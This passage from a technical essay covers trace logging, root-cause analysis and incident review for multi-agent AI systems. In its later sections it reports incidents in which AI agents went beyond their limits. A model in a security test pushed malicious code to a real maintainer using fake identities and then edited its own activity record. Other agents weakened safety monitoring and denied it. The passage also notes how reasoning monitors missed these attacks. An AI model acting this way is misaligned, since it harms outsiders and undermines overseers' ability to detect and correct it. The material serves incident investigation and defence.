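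Seyedghorban and colleagues used it to measure how a one-second delay spreads. They ran 30 programming tasks five times in each of three conditions: with no fault, with a delay in the first model call of the planning phase, and with a delay in a message from that phase. In a demonstration system with two agents, the delay in the model call added an average of 1.05 seconds to the running time, and the delay in the message added 1.30 seconds. In ChatDev, where agents in different roles design, write and test software through long conversations, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2 seconds.

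The paper interprets the ChatDev figures as a small delay cascading through many later steps, but chance may explain much of them. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very slow runs must have pulled up the averages, and by the median the model delay slowed runs more. A pause also doesn't change the text the agents read. ChatDev's conversations can take a different course each time, so some of the extra minutes may come from runs that would have been long anyway. Separating the effect of even a deliberate fault from ordinary variation takes many runs.

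### Ranking causes on a graph

Once a system has a graph, software can search it for the root cause. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, presents a program that does this without calling a language model. (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, use the same name for a separate logging framework, which records what an agent does but does not rank causes.)

The program builds its graph by linking consecutive actions by the same agent, the sending of each message to its receipt, and each step that produces data to the steps that use it. The first two kinds of link follow Lamport's first two rules. The program then starts at the step where the error appeared, collects every upstream step up to ten links away, and scores each one on 17 features in five groups. Position in the run has 70% of the weight and the shape of the graph has 20%. The remaining 10% covers wording such as "error" or "maybe",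 changes of agent, and stated confidence.

In a test on 550 failed runs, AgentTrace ranked the true root cause first in 94.9% of cases and took 0.12 seconds per run. GPT-4 found it in 68.5% of cases and took 8.3 seconds per run. In nearly half of its mistakes, GPT-4 named the step where the error appeared instead of the step that caused it. This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

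The 94.9% is unlikely to carry over to real systems. A program generated all 550 runs from templates, each with 8 to 15 actions and a single planted mistake. It put 60% of the mistakes at step 2 or 3, and position features alone were enough to identify the cause in 87.3% of runs. Wang argues that early errors also cause the most trouble in deployed systems. That is plausible, but this benchmark can't test it because it was built on that assumption.

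The published scoring formula also doesn't explain why position works so well. The position score is an average of four features. Two of them, a step's distance from the start of the run and its distance from the end, add up to the same total for every step, so they cancel out. The other two, the distance to the error and the depth in the graph, also cancel out when the steps form a single chain. Someone should check the formula against the released code.

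AgentTrace would also have trouble tracing the refund. It requires the step at which the error appeared, and no step in that run reported one. It finds data links by following variables, but the policy agent may have passed on the rate in an ordinary sentence. It also searches one run at a time, so it could at most identify the step where the note was read. The note was written in another run, which would be outside its graph.

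### Which faults a trace makes visible

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how much an ordinary trace reveals about different faults. They injected ten types of fault into each of five applications, including a database assistant and a book writer, in which agents communicate over A2A and call tools through MCP. Running each combination with five inputs produced 250 faulty traces. They added 25 fault-free traces, removed every sign of the injection, and asked language models to name the fault and the component responsible.

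The best of the five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault type first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%. The study did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so these figures are probably below what is now possible. The differences between faults are more informative than these overall figures, and the last column shows in how many of 25 traces DeepSeek's first three guesses included the right fault.

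| Fault | Where the evidence is | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Status | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | Status | 23 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | Duration | 11 |
| Agent responds 15 seconds late | Duration, mixed with the agent's own working time | 7 |
| Agent repeats the same tool call | Number of identical calls | 2 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Destination, for a reader who knows the right one | 10 |
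| Call goes to the wrong tool | Destination, for a reader who knows the right one | 3 |
| Oversized response fills the context | Size, compared with a normal run | 0 |
| Tool output is corrupted | Meaning of the output | 4 |
| Safety check approves a forbidden request | Meaning of the request, and the policy | 1 |

The faults in the first two rows leave an explicit error, and the model found nearly all of them. The next three show up in the trace's timings or repeated calls, but the model often missed them. Ordinary software might do better here, since counting identical calls takes a few lines of code, but Zhang and colleagues left such a detector to future work. Slow agents are harder to detect because an agent's working time normally varies. The requests with an injected 15-second delay took between 3 seconds less and 26 seconds more than in the normal run.

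The other faults can occur even when every status and duration is normal. Some are easier to find by comparison with a normal run of the same task. When the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B had such a run to compare against, its detection rate rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools. The comparison did not help with the failed safety check, since the check also returns "pass" in the normal run. Detection of corrupted outputs fell by 5 to 15 points across the models, because a plausible wrong answer looks like any other answer.

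A causal log could make it possible to detect some of these faults automatically. The researchers corrupted tool outputs between the tool and the agent, so hashes recorded on both sides would have differed. Hashes would not expose the mistake in the refund, because the note reached the policy agent exactly as it was written in September.

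## Which records does root-cause analysis need?

An engineer could find the mistake in the refund by comparing the text of note N-77 with the shop's current policy, but many traces don't contain that kind of text. A developer could record everything, but that costs money and puts customers' data in one more place, so it helps to know which records matter most.

### An experiment with missing records

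*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder diagnosis becomes when records are missing. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and a fixed team; and SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software. The researchers placed a small program between each system and its language model to forward every request and save a copy of it and the response, so they did not have to change the agents' code.

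The records fall into three groups:

- Metadata covers the whole run: the task, the list of agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's design and source code.
- Inputs are everything a model received at a step, including instructions, earlier messages and any text that the harness added.
- Outputs are what the model produced, with a log of any tool call, its arguments and its result.

For each run, three experienced developers labelled the component at fault and the failing step, which is the earliest step after which the run could no longer succeed. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then predicted both. The better of two methods that only read the records used GPT-4o as an agent that could list all the outputs and open the input of any step. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which GPT-4o named the labelled agent or component, and step accuracy is the share in which it named the exact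 step.

| Records available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| No inputs or metadata | 0.54 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o found the right step in about 66 of the 220 runs when it had all the records, and in about 37 when it had only the outputs. Removing the inputs and metadata thus lowered step accuracy from 0.30 to 0.17, a drop of 13 percentage points, or 43%. The paper's headline figure of 76% is the same difference expressed as a relative gain from 0.17. Step accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 0.28 to 0.16, when GPT-4o instead received the whole trace in one prompt.

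The refund shows why it helps to record inputs as well as outputs. The four outputs were "20%", "€80", "approved" and "€80 paid". The policy agent may have read an outdated note, misread a correct one or made up the rate, or the planner may have asked about the September sale. These mistakes need different repairs, but any of them could have produced these outputs.

Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent falls less. One reason may be that roughly half of the failures come from agents that browse the web or edit code, so a guess based on an agent's role is often right.

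Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an earlier benchmark of 184 failed runs that records only outputs. They concluded that developers could not reliably attribute the failures in at least 21% of the runs, or about 39, from those records.

Two other kinds of information also helped, but less. In the main tests, GPT-4o also received the task's correct answer or the results of the software tests, and without these its step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. In another test, GPT-4o could rerun part of the system by proposing up to three suspect steps, changing the input at each one and observing the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it identified the right step in about seven more runs, but barely changed agent accuracy. On this evidence, a team that records only outputs should start recording inputs before it builds a way to replay runs.

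The absolute accuracies are a poor guide to how well current models would do, since GPT-4o is old. The labels are also uncertain, since the developers' agreement on the failing step before they discussed the cases was 0.64, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. But the gap between the rows should partly remain with better models, because they still couldn't read notes that nobody recorded.

### The records and the questions they answer

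Chen and colleagues removed all the inputs at once, so their experiment doesn't show which parts of the input matter. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that identifying the smallest sufficient record is still an open problem. The answer depends on the question being investigated, and they suggest finding it by withholding one type of record at a time. The table below is therefore partly based on judgement. The values for the refund are invented.

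| Record | Question it answers | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Full input context | What text did the model receive? | The planner's question and note N-77 |
| Prompt and tool versions | Did someone change the system since the last good run? | Policy prompt 14, memory tool 2.3 |
| Responding model | Which model actually answered? | example-model-0914 |
| Sampling settings | How much could the output vary for the same input? | Temperature 0.3, no seed |
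| Tool arguments and results | Did the agent make a bad request, or did the tool return a bad result? | `read_memory("refund rate")` returned N-77 |
| Memory state | How old was the stored information, and which run wrote it? | N-77, version 1, 2 September |
| Retries | Did the action happen once, twice or not at all? | One payment attempt, accepted |
| Verdicts of checks | What did the check test, and against which rule? | Pass: 20% of €400 is €80 |

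The record of the input has to contain the full text that the harness sent. A developer who saves the prompt template and the source documents separately may later be unable to tell whether the harness cut a document short or left out an old message.

Sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible next tokens. A higher temperature gives more varied outputs, and a seed is a number that makes the random choices easier to repeat. Neither setting guarantees that a repeated run will give the same output. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro twice on their faulty traces through a commercial service, with the temperature at 0. The model's first choice of fault differed between runs in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed within a point. An engineer therefore needs the recorded output as well as the settings that produced it. Recording why the model stopped also helps,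 because an answer that reached its length limit may be missing its last instruction.

Root-cause analysis also needs saved tool results, because repeating a call may return something different. A web page may change by the next day, and a stock level within seconds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) adds that a program should record clock readings and random choices, since it may not get the same values again.

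#### Retries

Jarmak also describes a problem that a plain transcript often can't solve. If a transcript shows the same payment instruction twice, the customer may have received two payments, or the transcript may contain two records of one payment. To find out, an engineer needs separate records of four events:

1. The agent's software sent the request.
2. The payment service carried it out.
3. The response reached the agent's software.
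4. The software saved the result to permanent storage.

Suppose the payment agent pays the €80 and its software crashes before the fourth event. When it restarts, the payment appears unfinished, so it sends the request again. The customer receives €160 unless the payment service recognises the second request as a repeat. The usual protection is to give every attempt at one payment the same ID, such as R-20418.

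A crash can also destroy the records, because tracing software often holds spans in memory and sends them in batches. A log kept outside the agent's software, for example by a gateway in front of the payment service, would survive. It records what crossed the gateway but usually not why the agent sent it. According to the log survey by Wang and colleagues, few systems combine both kinds of record.

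Jarmak found no controlled study that compares separate event records with transcripts. The argument for separate records is still strong for actions that are hard to undo, because some of the four events can occur without the others, and each combination calls for a different response.

#### Verdicts of checks

If a check records only "pass", an engineer cannot tell from the record whether the approval was correct. The record should also include the rule, its version and the data that the check examined. In the refund case, the record would then show that the verifier checked the multiplication but not the rate.

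The recorded result of an automatic check can also lead directly to the cause of a failure. *AgentFixer* (2026) presents a diagnostic tool that traced one failure to a wrong field name, `applications` instead of `available_apps`. According to the paper, this was easier because the tool had the result of a check on the model's input. This is only one example, but such checks need little computation and their results take up little space.

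### What recorded reasoning is worth

Many models produce text about how to approach a problem before they answer, and developers often save it in the hope that it explains the decision. The logging framework by AlSayyad, Huang and Pal records this text in its own category, separate from the agent's operations and its exchanges with outside systems. The framework finds the text by searching the model's output for markers or named fields, so it records nothing if the model or its provider doesn't return any. The paper describes the design but doesn't test whether the category helps with finding faults.

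Recorded reasoning helps an engineer decide where to look. If the policy agent wrote "the memory note gives a refund rate of 20%", the engineer would know to open the note. The engineer can also check the reasoning against other records. If the agent had written that it took the rate from the policy page, but the tool log showed no request for that page, the engineer would know that the explanation was wrong.

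A model's recorded reasoning is weak evidence of why it did something, because models' accounts of their own influences are unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The note may therefore have affected the policy agent even if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it.

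Chen and colleagues reach a similar view from their benchmark. Who&When includes some reasoning text, but they argue that its missing inputs are the more serious gap. A team that can store only one of the two should store the inputs.

A model's reasoning can also be an input. If the harness keeps it in the context window or passes it to another agent, it can affect later steps even if it doesn't accurately explain the model's behavior, so the record of what those steps received should include it.

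Some tools reconstruct reasoning that the agent never wrote. The log survey describes one, Watson, that infers likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The inferred reasoning may suggest what to test next, but the trace should label it as another model's interpretation.

### Message text is off by default

OpenTelemetry's opt-in rule for message text also covers tool arguments, tool results, retrieved documents and search queries. A default trace can therefore contain agent names, models, timings and token counts, but none of the text. Even the outputs-only condition in the TraceElephant experiment gave the model more information than such a trace would.

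There are good reasons for this default. The text is often large, it may contain personal data that the law protects, and the people who maintain a system don't necessarily have the right to read its customers' messages. OpenTelemetry gives developers three options:

- Record no message text. This is the default.
- Put the text in the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules, for example while testing a system before release.
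- Keep the text in separate storage and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data.

The third option seems best for the shop. Engineers could investigate slow refunds using the spans, without access to anyone's messages, and could ask for the text of a run when its refund was wrong. But the conventions don't yet define a common form for the references, so another supplier's tool may not be able to follow them.

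#### Privacy and redaction

A refund request may contain a name, an address, bank details and a complaint about a medical product. Each agent might need only part of this, but a trace store collects it all. Jarmak warns that such a store gives its operators a great deal of power to observe people, and that even the IDs can reveal which users and agents deal with each other. Jarmak argues that when developers design the trace, they should decide who may read the records and what to remove from them.

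Redaction, which means removing or replacing sensitive text, is safest before the text leaves the agent's software. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for a function that edits messages before the software stores them. But redaction can destroy evidence. A filter that hides every number, in case one is a bank account number, would also hide the 20% and the €80. Replacing each customer's name with its own consistent code is better than deleting it, because an engineer can still tell whether two messages concern the same person.

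Automatic filters also miss some personal data. Before releasing TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues used a filter to remove file paths and possible personal identifiers, then inspected every trace by hand. They could do this for a few hundred runs on public test questions. A company with a million real conversations could inspect only a small sample, so it should assume that some personal data remains and restrict access to the traces.

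#### Storage

Full traces are large. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the median trace had about 108,000 tokens and the largest about 638,000. At four bytes per token, the median trace takes up about 430 kilobytes, so a million traces of that size would need about 430 gigabytes before compression. That fits on one ordinary disk, although indexing all the text for search will take more space.

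Much of this volume can be repetition, because an agent's harness usually resends the whole conversation at every step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the 50 inputs contain 1,275,000 tokens, but only 50,000 of them are new. The tracing software can store each message once and keep, for each model call, an ordered list of the messages it contained. The list must match what the harness sent, including any shortened messages or summaries that replaced the originals.

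Diagnosis doesn't require reading all the recorded text. Zhang and colleagues compared full traces with a compact version that has one line per span, showing its name, status, duration, output size, number of repeats and a short preview of the output. With the full traces, DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right fault first in 21.6% of cases, slightly less often than with the compact version. Reading the full traces cost $16.45 for the set, compared with $1.91 for the compact version. Companies still have reason to keep the full text, because many faults remained undetected in both versions and a preview may cut off the sentence that matters. A sensible approach is to start with the compact version and open the full text of suspicious steps.

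### Which runs to keep

Companies often save money by keeping only some of their traces. This is called sampling, but it is unrelated to a model's sampling settings. Companies can decide whether to keep a trace at the start of a run (head sampling) or after it has finished (tail sampling).

Suppose a shop's agents handle a million requests and one in 10,000 fails, which gives 100 failures. If the software keeps traces for a random 1% of runs, it keeps 10,000 traces, including on average one of the failures. The chance that it keeps none of the failures is 37% (0.99 to the power of 100). If a particular customer complains, the chance that the trace of their request exists is 1%.

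One failed run may be enough to fix one mistake, but finding a pattern takes more runs. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system in which agents look for patterns across many traces. Under its instructions, any finding from fewer than 20 traces counts as low confidence. At a sampling rate of 1%, the shop would have to handle about 20 million requests to collect 20 failures.

Head sampling works badly for root-cause analysis because the software has little information about a run when it decides whether to keep the trace. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available at that moment for an agent call, including the operation, provider, requested model and server address, but none of them indicates whether the run will fail.

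With tail sampling, the shop could keep every failure it detects and 1% of the other runs:

| | Head sampling at 1% | Tail sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traces kept | About 10,000 | About 10,099 |
| Failures among them | About 1 | 100, if the shop detects them all |
| Temporary storage | None for the other 99% | Every run until the decision |
| Decision by other companies | Can follow the flag in `traceparent` | Need a later message |

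Tail sampling keeps about 100 times as many failures for 1% more permanent storage, but it depends on detecting those failures. Every span in the refund trace counted as a success, so a rule that keeps only runs with errors would probably have discarded it. If automatic checks caught 40 of the 100 failures, the shop would keep those 40 and on average less than one of the other 60.

Customers find some of the remaining failures, but they may not complain until days or weeks later. The shop can keep all traces until most complaints have come in, then delete the ordinary ones. It can also keep every run that involves a payment, a deletion or another action that is hard to undo. This rule works even with head sampling if the shop knows from the start that a request concerns a refund.

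Tail sampling is harder when several companies take part. With head sampling, the shop can send its decision with the request in the sampled flag, but a tail-sampling decision is made after the request has been sent. The payment company must therefore keep its spans long enough for the shop to send it the trace IDs of the runs that matter. If the payment company deletes its spans after a day and the complaint arrives after a week, the shop will have only its own spans.

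A system can keep message text even when the sampler discards the span. OpenTelemetry recommends that a function that uploads text to separate storage should run in either case. The function also receives the span, so a developer can file the text under its trace ID. After a complaint, the shop could then find the policy agent's input even if the sampler had discarded the timings.

The shop should also keep some successful runs, because faults such as slow tools and oversized responses are easier to recognise when compared with a normal run of the same task. A random 1% sample of all traffic may include no normal run of a rare task, so the shop should instead keep a few successful runs of each type of request and replace them whenever a prompt, tool or model changes.

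## What else does an incident review need?

An engineer debugging the refund system wants to find and repair the fault. An incident review begins with harm or a near miss, and its readers include people who don't maintain the system, such as customers, business partners and regulators. They will ask why the shop let an agent pay out money based on an old note, and whether they can believe the shop's account.

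Suppose the shop discovers in December that it has overpaid 300 customers since the sale ended. Correcting note N-77 fixes the fault, but reviewers would still ask the questions below. The findings are invented for this example.

| Question | Useful records | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the payments? | The payment agent's limits, and the shop's rules on who may approve a refund | The agent could pay up to €500 alone, and nobody had approved that limit |
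| Which safeguards were on? | Settings at the time, with a history of changes | A manager switched off the alert for unusual refunds during the sale |
| Who was affected? | Every run that read the note, matched with payments | 300 customers, 12 of whom have since closed their accounts |
| When did people know? | Complaints, alerts and staff messages | A support worker reported the problem on 3 October |
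| Can others trust the record? | A history of who opened or changed the logs | An engineer edited three entries in November |

Authorisation is probably the hardest of these to reconstruct. Software can easily log an agent's permissions, which show what it was able to do. But whether it was allowed to take an action depends on instructions, contracts and company rules, which are usually in documents that tracing software never reads.

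### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to organise such a review. They borrow from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors are parts of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and scaffolding, which is roughly the harness.
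- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice an input, to understand it, to choose a sensible action or to carry the action out. The term describes flaws in an agent's visible behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

One incident can have causes in all three groups. In the refund case, the harness loaded notes without checking their age (system), the note was out of date (contextual), and the policy agent treated a sale offer as the normal rate (a failure of understanding). Each cause suggests a different repair, possibly by different people.

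The paper's main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning text to decide between these explanations.

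Much of this material is sensitive, so the proposal separates what a developer should put in an incident report from what it should keep and hand over on request:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Full inputs and outputs of every model and harness component, with times and IDs |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, public documentation, settings such as temperature | Training and design documents, change logs, and a secure way to run the same version |
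| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements | What the agent attempted, what came back, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

These lists largely overlap with the records needed for root-cause analysis. The main additions are access to the system, so that an outsider can reconstruct the incident, and a record of how the agent gained access to each tool. The agent might have used the customer's password, the developer's, or an account it created itself, and whether it had authority to act depends on which one it used.

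The three groups above have no obvious place for a manager who approved a bad limit or ignored a warning, although the aviation scheme the framework draws on has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. The framework is also a proposal, and the paper applies it only to public information about one vulnerability. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still described incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

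### The Mythos 5 test of July 2026

One of the best-documented incidents so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Seven models made 122 attempts. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

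In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer caught and rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

#### Permissions and safeguards

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents therefore didn't break out of anything. They had technical permission to use the internet but no authority to attack anyone on it.

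However, nobody had told them so explicitly, which UK AISI lists among the contributing factors, along with internet access that it had not reconsidered as models improved and the lack of monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some task instructions were also faulty because they prohibited using the network that an agent needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it received such instructions. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where the intended solution was available.

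UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That seems right, and step-by-step blame tends to miss such conclusions. Investigators looking for a single faulty component would have found Mythos 5 and might have stopped there, but most of AISI's immediate changes were to its own practices, including tighter network controls and live monitoring.

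#### The records each side used

General security monitoring raised the first alarm on the morning of 28 July, when it detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff then read the agent's transcript, found the code submission and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The conduct had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days.

Over the following days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading, and found a connection between runs that no single trace could have contained. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The runs shared no trace ID or private memory, so a causal log of the exercise would have had to treat a public website as a channel between them.

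AISI and Anthropic each published a deeper analysis on 23 October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) draws on new experiments and the unredacted transcript of the worst run, including the model's reasoning text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same transcript and those of the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions.

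The two investigations agree on a lot, but they weren't fully independent. The teams shared and discussed their findings, Anthropic was assessing its own model, and AISI was assessing an incident in its own test. The transcripts have therefore also gone to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

#### What the replay tested

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona" in the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, then telling the model the truth should have prevented it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by restarting the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. (A later section covers replay as a general method.)

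They used compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary so that the agent can continue. They first reworded the parts of the summary that wrongly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program generated fake tool responses so that nothing reached the internet. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

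With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued to prepare or attempt an attack, even in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. So a simple factual misunderstanding doesn't explain the behaviour well.

When the researchers also added a section to the summary that explicitly forbade the attack, Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. They rightly stress that three is too many, but the drop from 25 to three suggests that the lack of such an instruction, which AISI lists as a contributing factor, made a real difference.

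The experiment can't show whether the same facts would have changed the model's course at the beginning, because each replay started when the model had already spent a long time on its plan and was about to act. XenoSpectrum reports that early recognition of harm reduced attacks, but that attacks already under way almost never stopped.

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

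#### Conclusions and open questions

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion would let it carry on with the task. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have favoured each view some of the time. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file.

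Anthropic considered the conduct severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). XenoSpectrum says that Anthropic rated it about as serious as an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

The two organisations differ on why newer Claude models attack less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they more often suspected that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs.

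AISI also did not establish what in the model's training produced the behaviour. It suspects that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions when these helped them finish tasks, but it lacked the data to check. Much of its evidence comes from the reasoning and answers of the model under investigation, and the investigators were partly trying to determine how reliable those were.

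When the tested models continued the attack, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A monitor that searched for such mentions would have missed many attacks. Anthropic similarly judged that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

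### Delay and disclosure

A review should record at least four timestamps: when the first harmful action happened, when a system or person first detected something odd, when someone understood that outsiders were affected, and when those outsiders heard about it. Without all four, a late report could be due to slow detection, slow analysis or a decision to wait, and each calls for a different remedy.

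AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after the alarm. It had already notified GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, and worked with the site to inform the users the agent had contacted.

Detection can take far longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this group in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. It then widened the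 search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. No further case of similar severity appeared.

The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months because the first search did not cover the right transcripts. Investigators should therefore check which machines actually had a connection instead of relying on settings files, which record only the intended setup.

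OpenAI's disclosures raise the question of when to tell the people affected. Järviniemi and colleagues list several from August and September 2026, including notices about two incidents and a technical report on another involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

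Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates don't show whether OpenAI discovered the breach late or reported it late. Either way, the owner of a breached system needs to know quickly, because it holds logs that the agent's developer doesn't have and may delete them on a fixed schedule. If the portal kept logs for 60 days, most or all of its records from June would have been gone by September.

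The number of cases a company publishes is weak evidence of how often its agents misbehave, because it also depends on how hard the company searches and how much it reports. Publishing many cases can still make a company look worse than a competitor that publishes none.

### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Keeping old records lets reviewers check whether a new kind of incident has happened before. After the July test, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts it had kept from earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

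Commercial services often keep much less. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. The paper recommends a standard retention period that developers extend when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that handle money or use people's accounts.

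The extension has to cover every company involved, so the shop should ask the payment company to freeze its logs too. It also helps to name in advance who can order a freeze, since the engineer on duty at night may not have that authority.

Restricting access to the records protects customers and limits how many people could alter the evidence. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small group of researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked with redacted versions. A system should also log each person who opens the records. The log can't prove that the right people had access, or that nobody photographed a screen.

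### Showing that nobody changed the log

Incident reviewers have reason to distrust records that an agent can edit. When someone publicly challenged the code in the AISI test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). People may also have a motive to alter a log after an expensive mistake.

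A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The software computes a content hash for each log entry, and includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

```
entry 1   policy agent answers 20%     hash 1 = H(entry 1)
entry 2   planner computes €80         hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)
entry 3   payment agent pays €80       hash 3 = H(entry 3 + hash 2)
```

`H` is the hash function. If someone changes 20% to 10% in entry 1, hash 1 no longer matches the entry. Recomputing hash 1 makes hash 2 wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

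A person who controls the entire log can still recompute every hash or cut off the last few entries. The shop could make this tampering detectable by sending its latest hash to the payment company every hour. Any change to entries logged before the last hash was sent would then produce a mismatch with the payment company's copy, which the shop can't alter. Newer entries would remain unprotected, so the shop might also send a hash immediately after each large payment.

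Write-once storage keeps records from being changed or deleted before a set date. This preserves evidence, while a hash chain can only show that evidence is missing. But the owner may control the settings, and the storage also blocks corrections and deletions requested by customers. One solution to the deletion problem is to encrypt each customer's text before storing it and destroy the key when the text must be deleted.

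Neither method can reveal an event that the software never logged or show that an entry was true when written. In the AISI case, for example, the compaction summary described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", and a hash chain would have preserved that description.

Logs outside the agent's reach, such as a gateway's, help when entries are missing. AISI's alarm came from such monitoring. The agent's credentials must not let it write to those logs or switch them off. But a gateway log misses traffic that takes another route, and it may record that an encrypted message was sent but not what it contained. AISI's staff had to open the transcript to learn what the agent was doing.

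The most convincing evidence is a match between records that different parties control. If the shop's log, the payment company's log and the customer's bank statement all show €80, a forger would have had to change all three. The records would still match if €80 was the wrong amount to charge.

### What the EU AI Act requires

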